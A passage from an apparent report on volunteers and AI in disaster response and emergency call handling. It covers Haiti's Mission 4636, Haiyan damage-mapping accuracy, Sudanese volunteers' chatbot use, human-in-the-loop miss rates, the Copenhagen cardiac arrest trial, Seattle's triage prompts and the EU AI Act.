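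Most of the benefit seems to have come from sending supplies to large groups. Three people from Diquini, a district with bad roads on the far side of the capital from the airport, texted that no aid had reached them. The World Food Programme then delivered food there and reported about 2,500 people in need.

### Damage maps after Typhoon Haiyan

Volunteers can also map what they see in satellite images. When Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in November 2013, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), which organizes volunteer mappers for disasters, asked volunteers to map the affected area. By January 1, 2014, 1,670 people from 82 countries had contributed, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki page *Typhoon Haiyan*. In the first three weeks, volunteers added nearly 450,000 buildings and 35,000 roads, according to *The first three weeks of Typhoon Haiyan OpenStreetMap tracing* (AE35, 2013).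 They also marked 36,862 buildings as collapsed and 16,723 as damaged.

The American Red Cross, which had requested the damage tags, then checked them on the ground with REACH, a humanitarian research group. *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (IMPACT Initiatives, 2014) reports the results. Local university students visited 1,340 buildings in six municipalities. The students' maps showed each building's location but not its damage tag. The tags were right for 36% of the buildings.

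| Condition | Share of buildings, volunteers' tags | Share of buildings, ground visits |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 33% | 14% |
| Major damage | 29% | 39% |
| Partial or no damage | 38% | 47% |

Even 36% flatters the tags. Had the volunteers given out the same number of each tag at random, they would have been right for about

0.33 × 0.14 + 0.29 × 0.39 + 0.38 × 0.47 ≈ 0.34,

or 34% of the buildings. Tagging every building "undamaged" would have been right 47% of the time, because the comparison counted partial damage as undamaged.

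Of the buildings that volunteers marked as destroyed, only 16% had been destroyed and 15% had no damage. By these figures, the volunteers identified just over a third of the destroyed buildings. Half of the buildings they marked as undamaged had major damage or had been destroyed. An agency that sent tents to the streets with the most buildings marked as destroyed would have wasted some tents and missed many families who needed them.

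Much of this was due to the images. Each pixel covered about one square meter, so a house that had lost its roof could look like a ruin, and a house with collapsed walls under an intact roof looked undamaged. Researchers reexamined a small sample of buildings that volunteers had wrongly tagged as undamaged and found that most looked undamaged in the image, though in about a fifth of the cases the image did not explain the error. When the Red Cross announced its interim results, a mapper named Pierre complained on HOT's mailing list (*Interim Report*, 2014) that the summary and conclusion did not reflect the problem with the imagery. The final report puts that problem first.

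Delay accounts for some of the disagreement. The volunteers tagged buildings 7 to 10 days after the typhoon, and the students started 20 days after it. Repairs made in between would make the volunteers' tags look too pessimistic. Repairs can't explain why volunteers marked some damaged buildings as undamaged.

Volunteers overstated the damage most in Tacloban, the city that dominated the news. The researchers suspect that people who had seen the footage expected to find destroyed buildings. The volunteers later mapped Carles at the Red Cross's request, after first checking the buildings against images from before the storm. They never overstated the damage there, but only 39% of their tags were correct.

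A model that works from the same images as volunteers cannot detect the walls either. But aid agencies now use AI to assess building damage, and *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. The World Food Programme used SKAI to find damaged buildings after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, and the United Nations Development Programme used RAPIDA after this year's earthquakes in Venezuela. Sharper images should help these tools as much as they help people. However, Ali and colleagues also cite research in which people graded the same buildings differently in drone and satellite pictures, so a model trained on volunteers' labels of satellite pictures may learn their mistakes.

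Relief workers could use the streets and buildings that volunteers drew even where the damage tags were wrong. Stowell, in *How OpenStreetMap Used Humans and Machines to Map Affected Areas*, writes that the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières relied on the resulting maps. HOT has since built an AI tool, fAIr, that proposes building outlines for a mapper to accept or correct.

### Volunteers who work for an agency

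In Haiti, the volunteers had to find responders who would take their reports. *Open Source for Humanitarian Action*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes how mappers and aid groups afterward agreed on procedures and how Ushahidi helped set up the Standby Task Force, whose trained volunteers can start work immediately after a disaster. In 2011, the American emergency manager Jeff Phillips extended the idea with the virtual operations support team. Its trained volunteers, often emergency managers from other places, monitor social media and handle public messages for one agency at its request.

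Cobb, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Designing for the Deluge*, interviewed six emergency professionals and three digital volunteers about how volunteer groups work. They recruited participants through a Twitter hashtag for people interested in social media and emergencies, so the study covers committed volunteers and nobody who had quit.

A group typically had 3 to 15 active members who rarely met in person. They divided the work by giving each person different search terms, a different area or a different kind of report, such as injuries or damage. In a support team, the emergency manager tells the team leader what the agency needs. The leader turns these needs into "missions" in a shared spreadsheet. Members copy useful posts into the spreadsheet by hand and discuss in a chat room whether to believe them.

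One volunteer leader usually watched eight to ten columns of tweets at the same time and once watched 26. She said even an experienced volunteer like her needed at least 45 minutes to get used to a new team. Her teams changed leaders every four hours because the work was draining. Members worked alone at home, reading about people trapped under buildings, and often never learned whether anyone had used what they found.

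A language model could save these teams a lot of tedious work by filling in the spreadsheet, grouping repeated posts and writing the handover notes when leaders change. But it would also take away the tasks newcomers learn on. Groups started new members on flagging posts, which takes little experience, and did not let them publish anything until they had worked beside experienced volunteers for a while. Cobb and colleagues argue that a group can't last unless such beginners gradually take on central roles. A team that gives all the flagging to a model will save hours during a flood but may later have nobody to lead it.

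### Translating, labeling and locating

Language models can replace volunteers for most translation, at least as a first draft, in the languages they handle well. This would have removed the largest share of the volunteers' work in Haiti. For languages with less training data, people who speak them still need to check urgent messages. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which a model rated the urgency of the same simulated emergency very differently depending on the language.

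Models can also replace most labeling. Volunteers in Haiti made errors often enough that a current model might well do better, but the HumAID scores can't show this because they come from different messages and categories. A fair test would be to give a model the Haiti texts with clear category definitions and have Creole speakers judge its labels alongside the volunteers'.

How much automation helps in locating people depends on how they describe where they are. After the earthquakes in southern Turkey in February 2023, survivors and their relatives posted addresses online, often as screenshots of text messages. Within hours, volunteer programmers organized on the chat service Discord and began to build the site Afet Harita ("disaster map"). Their software extracted the text from the screenshots, and models of the BERT family identified the addresses and the kind of help people wanted. The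 site put the results on a map for search and rescue teams. This replaced the manual work of the Haiti response, in which people had clicked on the map to place each message.

Turkish survivors mostly gave written addresses, which software can look up, while Haitians often used local names that appeared on no map. Creole speakers took a median of less than five minutes to translate a message and locate it. The students in Boston, who spoke no Creole, took more than four hours and were about as accurate. But accuracy improved significantly when the students corrected locations that Creole speakers had already marked. A model could probably do the students' part in seconds, but it would still need a first guess from someone who knows the area.

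### Local knowledge, judgment and trust

Volunteers from Haiti also had contacts there. When someone on Facebook asked about a hospital in Port-au-Prince, the volunteer who saw the post was a cousin of the man who ran the hospital, and passed on a phone number in Haiti. Others called people back to ask about an injury or explain where to find an aid station. A model can text the same questions to many more people, but it has no personal contacts in Haiti. An agency that dismisses its volunteers because the software translates well will lose this local knowledge, perhaps without noticing, because it doesn't appear in the translations.

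Judgment is harder to separate from the tasks. The phone company Digicel offered to send a message about 4636 to every phone on its network. The organizers refused because they could not have handled the replies and feared that people would wait for help that was not coming instead of looking after themselves. A model could estimate the number of replies and list the risks, which would speed up the decision. But the organizers had to answer for the choice, and they knew how little help was available.

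Volunteers can lose all trust in a mapping project if it shares their work against their wishes. In 2011, the United Nations asked volunteers to map reports from the civil war in Libya. Libyans and people with close ties to the country joined on the condition that the map stayed private. When the UN made it public, every Libyan volunteer left. Putting such reports into a commercial chatbot could have a similar effect, even if nobody outside the company sees them.

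### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

Volunteers in Sudan have to weigh the same concerns today. The Emergency Response Rooms, named after the WhatsApp groups where they began, are a network of more than 700 local groups with over 26,000 members. They run kitchens, support hospitals and distribute aid in a war that began in April 2023. Ali and colleagues surveyed 89 members and, in August and September 2026, interviewed 15, nine of whom used generative AI in this work.

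Of those surveyed, 55% used AI for their work, 34% did not and 11% were unsure. About 65% agreed that it could be useful in fast-paced work, but only 42% agreed that its output was usually accurate. Half worried about exposing sensitive information, and fewer than half had a stable enough internet connection. Members passed the survey on to people they knew, so these figures do not show how common AI use is across the network.

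The volunteers found chatbots most valuable when they could not reach an expert. One was inspecting solar panels at a dialysis center without a measuring tape and was unlikely to be able to return. He had Google's Gemini estimate from photographs whether shadows would fall on the panels, then took the result to the engineer, who had already allowed for the problem. Another volunteer imagined a girl having a seizure when fighting made it too dangerous to take her to a doctor. In that case, nobody nearby would be able to tell whether the chatbot's advice was wrong.

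Several volunteers said they could not learn what people needed from a model. A medical coordinator used AI to organize material but took the ideas for her projects from volunteers, because "AI does not know the actual situation." Another pointed out that prices and exchange rates could change within a week, before a project started.

Volunteers risked losing the trust of donors as well as of the people receiving aid. One team wrote a proposal itself and had AI arrange it into tables, but the donor suspected that AI had written the whole thing. A volunteer who worked on women's programs would not upload lists of the people they helped, even to convert handwriting into a document. Three participants who described similar limits also described uploading names, numbers or original records, though it is unclear whether they had removed identifying details first. A medical volunteer at the front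 was in danger before he could type anything, because fighters searched phones for signs of support for the other side. He recalled that "having a phone was itself a crime".

The volunteers also relied on each other to use AI. They shared paid accounts, and those with better internet connections did tasks for colleagues without them. Someone who knew the subject then checked the result. A communications volunteer wanted people to learn a task before handing it to AI because otherwise, he said, "instead of it being your assistant, you become its assistant."

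### Do agencies still need volunteers?

People who favor replacing volunteers with models can cite speed and endurance. At its peak, Mission 4636 could process about 10,000 messages a day, or one for every thousand people in Haiti. If 1% of the population had texted at once after a rumor on the radio, the backlog would have taken ten days to clear. A model could clear it in hours. Volunteers also leave when news coverage fades. Work at Tufts fell by 80% between the second and third weeks, even though Haitians sent the most messages in the third. Models do not burn out, and using them would spare volunteers from spending nights reading pleas from people they cannot help.

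At least 90% of the Mission 4636 workforce in the Haiti response was Haitian, either in Haiti or abroad. Even if a language model had done all the translating, labeling and locating, it would not have replaced the volunteers' phone calls, and someone would still have had to find a responder willing to accept the reports. Mission 4636 found one through a contact at the US State Department. Support teams have one from the start because an emergency manager calls them in.

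This is a good argument for keeping people who know the place, but a weaker one for keeping thousands of them. If a model handles the ordinary messages, a few dozen people could take those that it cannot locate or that need a call. These people could be paid. By the sixth week, paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais were taking over from the volunteers. The organizers estimated that paying people to process every message would have cost between $200,000 and $300,000. If a model did most of that work, the same money could pay local people to call the senders back.

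A small group of volunteers is useful only if its members know the affected places, and an agency can't tell in advance which places those will be. In Haiti, open recruitment through Facebook groups and friends of friends brought in a hospital director's cousin. A county can do this on a smaller scale by recruiting a few residents of each town before a flood and practicing with them. If a message then asks for help at "mil rd nr feed store" and the model lists three Mill Roads, one of the residents should know which road has the feed store.

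## Human review and automated decisions in emergency calls

Suppose the resident of Mill Road gets through to 911 after all. Software can assist the call taker by transcribing or translating what the resident says. It can also make recommendations, for example that the call taker treat the call as a water rescue and move it up the queue. Or it can answer the phone itself and decide whether to send a boat.

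The same mistake does more harm as the program takes over more of the call. If a transcript changes "she can't climb the stairs" to "she can climb the stairs", a call taker who heard the resident will probably ignore the error. If a program suggests a priority based on that transcript, the house may drop down the queue unless the call taker objects. If the program handles the call alone, no call taker has heard the resident and can catch the mistake.

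Officials often respond to such worries by promising to keep a human "in the loop". Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that a Seattle council member used the phrase at a September 2026 hearing about AI on 911 medical calls. But arrangements described this way can differ more than tenfold in how many urgent calls they miss.

### What "a human in the loop" can mean

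Suppose a model misses 10% of urgent calls, a person misses 20%, and their errors are independent. If both hear every call and either can raise the alarm, the center misses only the calls that both of them miss:

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%.

If the person hears only the calls that the model flags, both have to recognize an urgent call before anyone acts on it:

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, or 28%.

The second arrangement is worse than having no model at all, because the model discards some calls that the person would have caught.

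Many real systems lie between these two. The person and the model both hear every call, but only the person can act. The result then depends on how often the person heeds a correct alert about a call they would otherwise have missed. If that share is h, the center misses

0.2 × (1 − 0.9h)

of its urgent calls, which is 2% if the person heeds every such alert and 20% if the person heeds none.

| Arrangement | Urgent calls missed out of 1,000 |
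|---|---|
| Both hear every call, and either can raise the alarm | 20 |
| The person goes along with the model on every call | 100 |
| Both hear every call, and the person heeds a quarter of the useful alerts | 155 |
| The person works alone | 200 |
| The person hears only what the model flags | 280 |

In practice, the model's and the person's errors won't be independent, since a whispering caller or a bad line makes a call harder for both. In the extreme case, the person misses every call that the model misses. The center then misses 100 calls if either can raise the alarm and 200 if the person hears only flagged calls. The gap is smaller than it would be with independent errors, but the center still misses fewer calls when either can raise the alarm.

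If either the model or the person can raise the alarm, the center acts on all the false alarms from both.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested how dispatchers respond to a model's alerts. A dispatcher can coach a caller through chest compressions only after recognizing that the patient's heart has stopped. Dispatchers fail to recognize up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

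*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial. The model, an earlier kind of system than today's chatbots, turned speech into text and estimated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. If the probability passed a threshold, a prominent alert could appear on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who heeded it were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

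Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls, about three quarters of those the service received, because the servers could not handle them all. Of these calls, 1,110 (0.7%) concerned confirmed cardiac arrests. The model recognized 85.0% of them and the dispatchers 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the calls the model flagged were cardiac arrests, compared with 55.8% of those the dispatchers identified as cardiac arrests. Most of the model's flags were wrong because cardiac arrests were so rare, even though it wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the other calls.

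For each of the 5,242 eligible calls that the model flagged, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The researchers removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which somebody had already started compressions, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognized by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
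| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. If the dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognized the other 22 arrests in the first group and recognized the rest about 20 seconds sooner.

The trial leaves open whether alerts help dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognized 90.5% of the arrests that the model had flagged, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. The 2.6-point difference they found is compatible with effects from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts and done better on the calls without one.

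The trial shows that a model can recognize emergencies better than dispatchers without making the dispatchers much better at it. It can't show whether dispatchers became less alert when the model didn't flag a call, because the trial included only flagged calls.

### Why people ignore alerts

Of the 2,581 alerts assigned to dispatchers' screens, 2,122 (82%) were false. Dispatchers who see four or five false alerts for every true one will reasonably learn to discount the alerts.

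Most of the true alerts were for arrests that dispatchers would have recognized anyway. At the miss rate of the group without alerts, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests, so only about one alert in 85 concerned an arrest they would otherwise have missed. With the alerts, they missed 22. The alerts may therefore have helped them recognize eight more arrests, although chance could also explain the difference.

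*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the alerts also came without reasons. A dispatcher questioning a frightened caller has no time to work out what triggered the alert. An alert that quoted the caller's words, such as "he's making a snoring noise", would be quicker to judge, because the noise could be gasping, which can be a sign of cardiac arrest.

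Blomberg and colleagues conclude that they should have given dispatchers more training and that the model needs to raise fewer false alarms. Another option is to take the decision away from the dispatcher. They calculate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognized 54 more arrests across both groups and sent 1,519 more ambulances out with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra trips for each additional arrest recognized. If a service decided in advance that this was worthwhile, the alert could send the ambulance automatically while the dispatcher kept talking to the caller, as in the first row of the earlier table.

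### Why people follow alerts too readily

Automation bias is the opposite problem, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. *From 911 to Hospital*, the interview study of ambulance clinicians, reviews earlier research which found that people rely more on an AI's suggestion, and are more likely to follow it blindly, when they have had little time to consider the case themselves. People who monitor an automated system also notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves.

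Call takers have little time and a lot to do during an emergency call, so conditions are poor for checking a machine's decisions. A center can sometimes improve these conditions by having the call taker enter a priority before the software shows its own. The extra step would do no harm on a call about a sore knee, but it would delay help for a cardiac arrest.

After months of false alerts, a dispatcher may become too quick to dismiss new ones, yet still assume that a call without an alert can't be serious. A center that measures only how often staff overrule the software will detect the first habit but miss the second.

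### Prompts that send less help

Which of these habits is more dangerous depends on what the software recommends. The Copenhagen alerts recommended sending more help, so a dispatcher who wrongly followed one sent an ambulance unnecessarily. Seattle's prompts recommend sending less, so a dispatcher who wrongly follows one could leave a patient without enough help.

Since December 2023, software from Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen model, has analyzed every medical call to the Seattle Fire Department. It prompts dispatchers to transfer some callers to nurses in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). The nurses can give advice, arrange an online appointment or a ride to a clinic, or order an ambulance. If a dispatcher follows a mistaken prompt, a seriously ill person may wait for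 hours.

The department says that dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti announced that transfers to the nurse line had risen by 50%, which a department spokesperson later corrected to 32%. The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026) infers from the rise that dispatchers follow the prompts more often than not, but that can't be inferred without knowing how many prompts they saw. If transfers rose from 100 to 132 a week, the extra 32 could have come from 40 prompts or from 400. To tell whether dispatchers check the prompts, the department would need to know how many they saw, how many they followed, and what happened to callers when dispatchers followed a prompt and when they didn't.

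Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a coauthor of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently. He said in 2025 that this had not happened, but he considered the system proven and wanted to use it for more serious calls.

The outcomes are hard to check because the city stopped tracking how long callers wait for an ambulance that a nurse has ordered. In 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than 10 hours after dispatchers transferred her to the nurse line, and she was later found dead in her home. The live prompts played no part, since they began more than a year later. But the case shows how dangerous a wrong transfer can be, and the city would have difficulty finding out if a prompt caused one. In September 2026, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

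The callers did not know about the software. A technology officer for the city warned the department in 2019 that AI on medical calls could be biased by race, accent or disability, and recommended planning to share details with the public. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) and The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), the department did little or nothing about the warning. Experts have since called on the department to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation is complete.

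The concern is plausible, because the fire chief told the council that the software responds to callers' pace and tone as well as their words. People in pain don't all sound alike, and a caller speaking a second language may sound slow or flat. Dispatchers can overrule the prompts, but if the prompts wrongly single out one group more often, that group depends more on dispatchers noticing the errors.

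The department has been more open about a newer project that only assists crews. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a trial, scheduled to begin in August 2026, in which ambulance crews will use Corti software to transcribe their conversations with patients. Crew members will still write their own notes, which will count as the correct record. They will correct the transcript before a language model extracts the medical details, then check those details and copy them into the patient's record by hand. They will tell patients about the software, and patients can refuse it. Checking everything this carefully may take up much of the time the software saves, and crews who find few errors may stop looking for them.

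### Calls that software answers alone

*Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports the views of 740 emergency communications professionals in December 2026. It found that 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents thought centers should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers.

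The 42% includes both centers that use AI every day and centers that are still considering it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gives a share of two thirds, apparently from the same survey but with a broader category. It credits the research to APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, and RapidSOS, which sells software to 911 centers. Neither figure shows how many centers use AI in handling urgent calls.

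AI already handles some calls from start to finish on non-emergency lines, which people use to report things like noise and parked cars. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, says its AI agent, Ava, has taken more than 220,000 such calls. Boulder's police announced an agent called Ashley in October 2026 (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). A regional center in Massachusetts is introducing one in phases (*Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, Firehouse, 2026).

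Automating non-emergency calls is appealing because they often go to the same people who answer 911. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), a paper by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reports that AI tools cut non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at one Colorado center and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California. The agency strongly favors adoption, and it drew its evidence from a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders.

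These figures measure how much work the software saves staff, but not how often it mishandles a caller. People sometimes call the non-emergency line about a possible emergency, such as a smell of rotten eggs in the basement that could be a gas leak. If the agent files the call as a garbage complaint, no person hears it, because staff hear only what the model flags.

If 1% of Snohomish's 220,000 callers had been describing an emergency and the agent had passed on 98% of those calls, it would have missed 44 emergencies. Staff can look for such errors by listening to a random sample of the calls that the agent closed. If they review 3,000 calls and find no missed emergency, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of missed emergencies is below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to 220 among 220,000 calls. At two minutes a call, the review would take 100 hours.

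New Orleans lets AI screen some duplicate reports of car crashes when no call taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). The software may well help, since these calls would otherwise go unanswered. But a caller who seems to be reporting a known crash may know that a passenger has stopped breathing, or may be looking at a second crash half a mile away, so the software should ask for new information before it treats a call as a duplicate.

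### Practice calls with a simulated caller

Language models can also help train call takers, without being used on live calls. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a training system that Vanderbilt University researchers built with Nashville's 911 center. Training one new call taker can take up to 720 hours of one-on-one instruction, and many centers don't have enough experienced staff to provide it.

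Trainees answer a normal phone, and a model such as GPT-5.2 plays the caller. Trainers choose from 57 types of incident and 100 caller profiles, which vary in age, emotion, language and vulnerability. The researchers had assumed that more types of incident would improve training, but when Nashville's staff tried a prototype, they found that the variety of callers mattered more. A calm English speaker reporting a heart attack tests different skills from a panicked caller with little English.

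After each call, the system checks the trainee's performance against 1,651 requirements from the center's rules. The researchers first gave a language model the transcript and rules together, but this did not work well enough. When they lengthened the input from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (word fragments), a Llama 3.2 model solved 42% of problems, down from 78%. They therefore wrote each rule as a logical formula. The model now answers only narrow questions, such as whether the call taker asked for an address in the first three turns, and an ordinary program applies the formula.

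On 1,244 real calls, this method's grades agreed with expert assessments 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best method that relied on a language model alone. In six months, 190 staff completed 1,120 practice sessions with the system. These results don't show whether trainees then do better on real calls.

The records also show how stress affects people's judgment of software. One trainee reported a system error after getting no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address and never confirmed it. If the center had trusted the complaint, it might have changed a program that was working correctly.

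A simulator of this kind could also train people to work with alerts. Trainers could insert a false alert in one practice call and omit a needed alert from another, then see which trainees noticed. This would measure both kinds of error from the Copenhagen discussion without putting a caller at risk.

### Dividing the work

The SAPEA review distinguishes standardized tasks, which suit AI, from unusual situations and moral trade-offs, which don't. For a call center, this suggests that software could transcribe calls and detect common emergencies, while people handle unusual calls and decide who has to wait. The Copenhagen model fits this division because it had many recorded calls to learn from and recognized more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did.

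Nobody knows whether an emergency call is routine until someone has listened to it. A call about a smell in the basement, for example, can sound routine at first. A center that gives routine calls to software therefore also relies on it to spot unusual ones. One safeguard is to let callers reach a person at any point by asking, and to have the software transfer them whenever its confidence is low.

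### Emergency calls under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies some AI systems as "high-risk", including those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, fire or medical crews, set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients. The Act therefore covers programs that only recommend a priority as well as those that send an ambulance automatically.

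The Act exempts some systems that do a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision, so plain transcription would probably be exempt from the high-risk rules. A summary that leaves out half of what the caller said is harder to exempt, because the dispatcher may base a decision on it. Software on a non-emergency line might also count as high-risk, since it has to separate emergencies from other calls.

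Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks, state how accurate the systems are, and design them so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system need to be aware of automation bias, which the Act names, and must be able to interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system. The service that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and a public body must also assess how the system could affect people's rights before using it.

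These requirements are more specific than a promise to keep a human in the loop, but they set no maximum share of urgent calls that a center may miss. A right to overrule the software also does little for a dispatcher who has ten seconds to use it. Seattle's dispatchers can already ignore the prompts, so if the Act applied there, the bigger change would be requiring the supplier to state the system's accuracy.

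The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses of AI listed in the Act, including emergency calls, and the later one to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so a European call center that installs a triage program before December 2027 may have several more years before the rules apply to it.

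## Trials and lasting use

A European call center that buys a triage program will eventually get accuracy figures from the supplier. The usefulness of those figures depends on how the supplier obtained them, because people call a tool "tested" after anything from an afternoon with old tweets to years of daily work.

### Five kinds of trial

| Kind | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
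|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A model works through recorded cases with known answers | Which model makes fewer errors on those cases | Whether anyone can use the output |
| Demonstration | Developers run the tool on cases they chose or wrote | That the tool can work | How often it fails |
| Exercise | Staff use the tool in an invented emergency | Whether people understand it and act on it under pressure | Whether real messages resemble the invented ones |
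| Pilot | Staff use the tool in their real work for a limited time | Whether it fits the work and saves time | How it copes with a disaster, unless one happens |
| Routine use | Staff rely on the tool after the project team has left | That somebody thinks it worth keeping | Whether the public is better off |

The HumAID scores are benchmark results, and De Silva's ranking of invented pleas for help is a demonstration. Success in one kind of trial is weak evidence of success in the next. Copenhagen's model recognized cardiac arrests better than dispatchers did, but its alerts made no significant difference to the dispatchers' own recognition. Even routine use doesn't prove that a tool helps. Seattle's dispatchers have used Corti's prompts since 2023, and outsiders still can't tell whether callers benefit.

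A pilot usually misses the event that the tool is for. If a county has a serious flood about once in ten years, a six-month pilot there has roughly a 5% chance of including one. Ten such counties that each run the pilot for six months have five years of experience between them, and the chance that at least one of them floods is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or 41%, if their floods are independent. Neighboring counties tend to flood together, so the ten should lie on different rivers.

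### Why research tools rarely became routine

By the early 2020s, researchers had published hundreds of papers on software that filters, ranks, maps or summarizes social media posts about disasters. To find out how agencies used social media in practice, Purohit, Buntain and colleagues surveyed about 150 emergency professionals in the United States and Europe from March to September 2022 and interviewed 11 of them for *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025).

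Agencies had clearly taken up social media. Local staff in particular rated it very highly for learning how bad a disaster was and for informing the public, and some used it before disasters to build a following they could mobilize later. The survey probably overstates enthusiasm somewhat, because the researchers recruited respondents through professional mailing lists and LinkedIn, and people who care about social media are more likely to answer a survey about it. But crisis informatics research had changed agencies' work much less than researchers had hoped, and Purohit and colleagues describe barriers that better software only partly removes.

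Policy is one obstacle to lasting use. Some organizations discourage or forbid staff from using social media in their work, and a more accurate filter doesn't change that rule. Many agencies also restrict the entry of sensitive information into outside AI systems, according to Jensen and colleagues, which may limit the use of language models.

Geolocation means working out exactly where the event in a message took place. Language models help with this only if the message describes the place.

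Practitioners also worried about information quality. They had trouble with incomplete reports and with judging why somebody had posted. A common complaint was that programs for detecting misinformation don't catch all misleading messages, or even enough of them. Researchers and practitioners were applying different standards. An F1 of 0.76 may be the best result in a paper, but an officer who has to answer for missed messages may find it useless. The two sides could have agreed early on what share would be enough and then built for that.

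The public had meanwhile spread across several platforms, each with its own formats and access rules. A program that reads only one platform covers only that platform's users. A language model can easily handle different formats, but it can't gain access to a closed neighborhood group.

Some of the tools were also built for work that agencies weren't doing. A 2014 survey of emergency staff in 32 European countries, which Purohit and colleagues cite, found that services used social media mainly to send out information, while most of the software helped them collect it.

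### When Twitter restricted its data

Most of the research tools collected posts through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs request data from Twitter. In 2023 the company, soon renamed X, restricted free access to the API.

A classifier trained on old tweets could still label any tweet pasted into it, but a monitoring tool needs a steady supply of new ones. A university team or county that couldn't get or afford the new access had a working program but no new tweets to run it on. Purohit and colleagues write that the change complicated the work of both researchers and practitioners. Their survey had closed before the change, so they could not measure how many tools stopped. Some continued, including NICT's D-SUMM, which was still searching posts after the Noto earthquake in January 2024.

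The restriction affected benchmarks too. Researchers in 2026 were still testing GPT-5.1 on HumAID's tweets, the newest of which date from 2019.

A tool built on a language model can lose access to social media posts in the same way, and the supplier can also withdraw or change the model. An agency can reduce the risk of losing posts by collecting reports itself, through a text number or a chatbot like Japan's SOCDA. It can also keep a set of test messages and rerun them whenever the model changes.

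### What agencies can buy

Agencies can now choose from 1,179 finished products from 717 companies, according to a count by Jensen and colleagues for RAND, a research organization. Their assessment, published in August 2026, covers how hard these products would be to adopt. About 53% serve disaster response, 36% recovery and only 12% preparedness, although emergency managers spend most of their time on preparedness.

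Roughly 78% of the products stop working without a continuous internet connection, and another 11% can keep working through short interruptions. Only 10%, or about 118 products, work fully offline. A product that depends on the cloud can also fail while the county's own network is working, if the company's servers go down or too many customers use them at once.

Help may be hard to get when that happens, because 68% of the companies don't advertise round-the-clock technical support. About one product in five is an add-on that needs another product, so a county that buys one also depends on the other's price and continued availability. Some 62% of the products need technical work to connect them to existing systems. Few companies publish prices, and Jensen and colleagues gave up on reporting prices after searching company pages, government contracts and council agendas.

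Some chatbots help survivors find and apply for assistance, but few tools help run shelters or reunite families, and no product is dedicated to counseling large numbers of people after a disaster. A family whose home floods may deal with FEMA, a state program, a lender and two charities, but most case management software tracks the family's contacts with only one of them.

The assessment by Jensen and colleagues describes the market well but is not a guide to product quality. They collected the information from public sources with the help of language models, then checked it with software and people, but did not observe anyone using a product. This method favors companies with a strong web presence and can miss services that companies don't advertise, such as night support. Nearly three quarters of the products have documented use at several sites or worldwide, but the worldwide ones are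 mostly general software from companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose customers may have nothing to do with disasters. Jensen and colleagues list whether language models can support emergency management tasks effectively among the questions that still need research.

Small offices are the furthest from testing or adopting language models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2025 national study in which 39% of local offices serving fewer than 50,000 people said they could not get access to AI.

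### The European Commission's crisis laboratory

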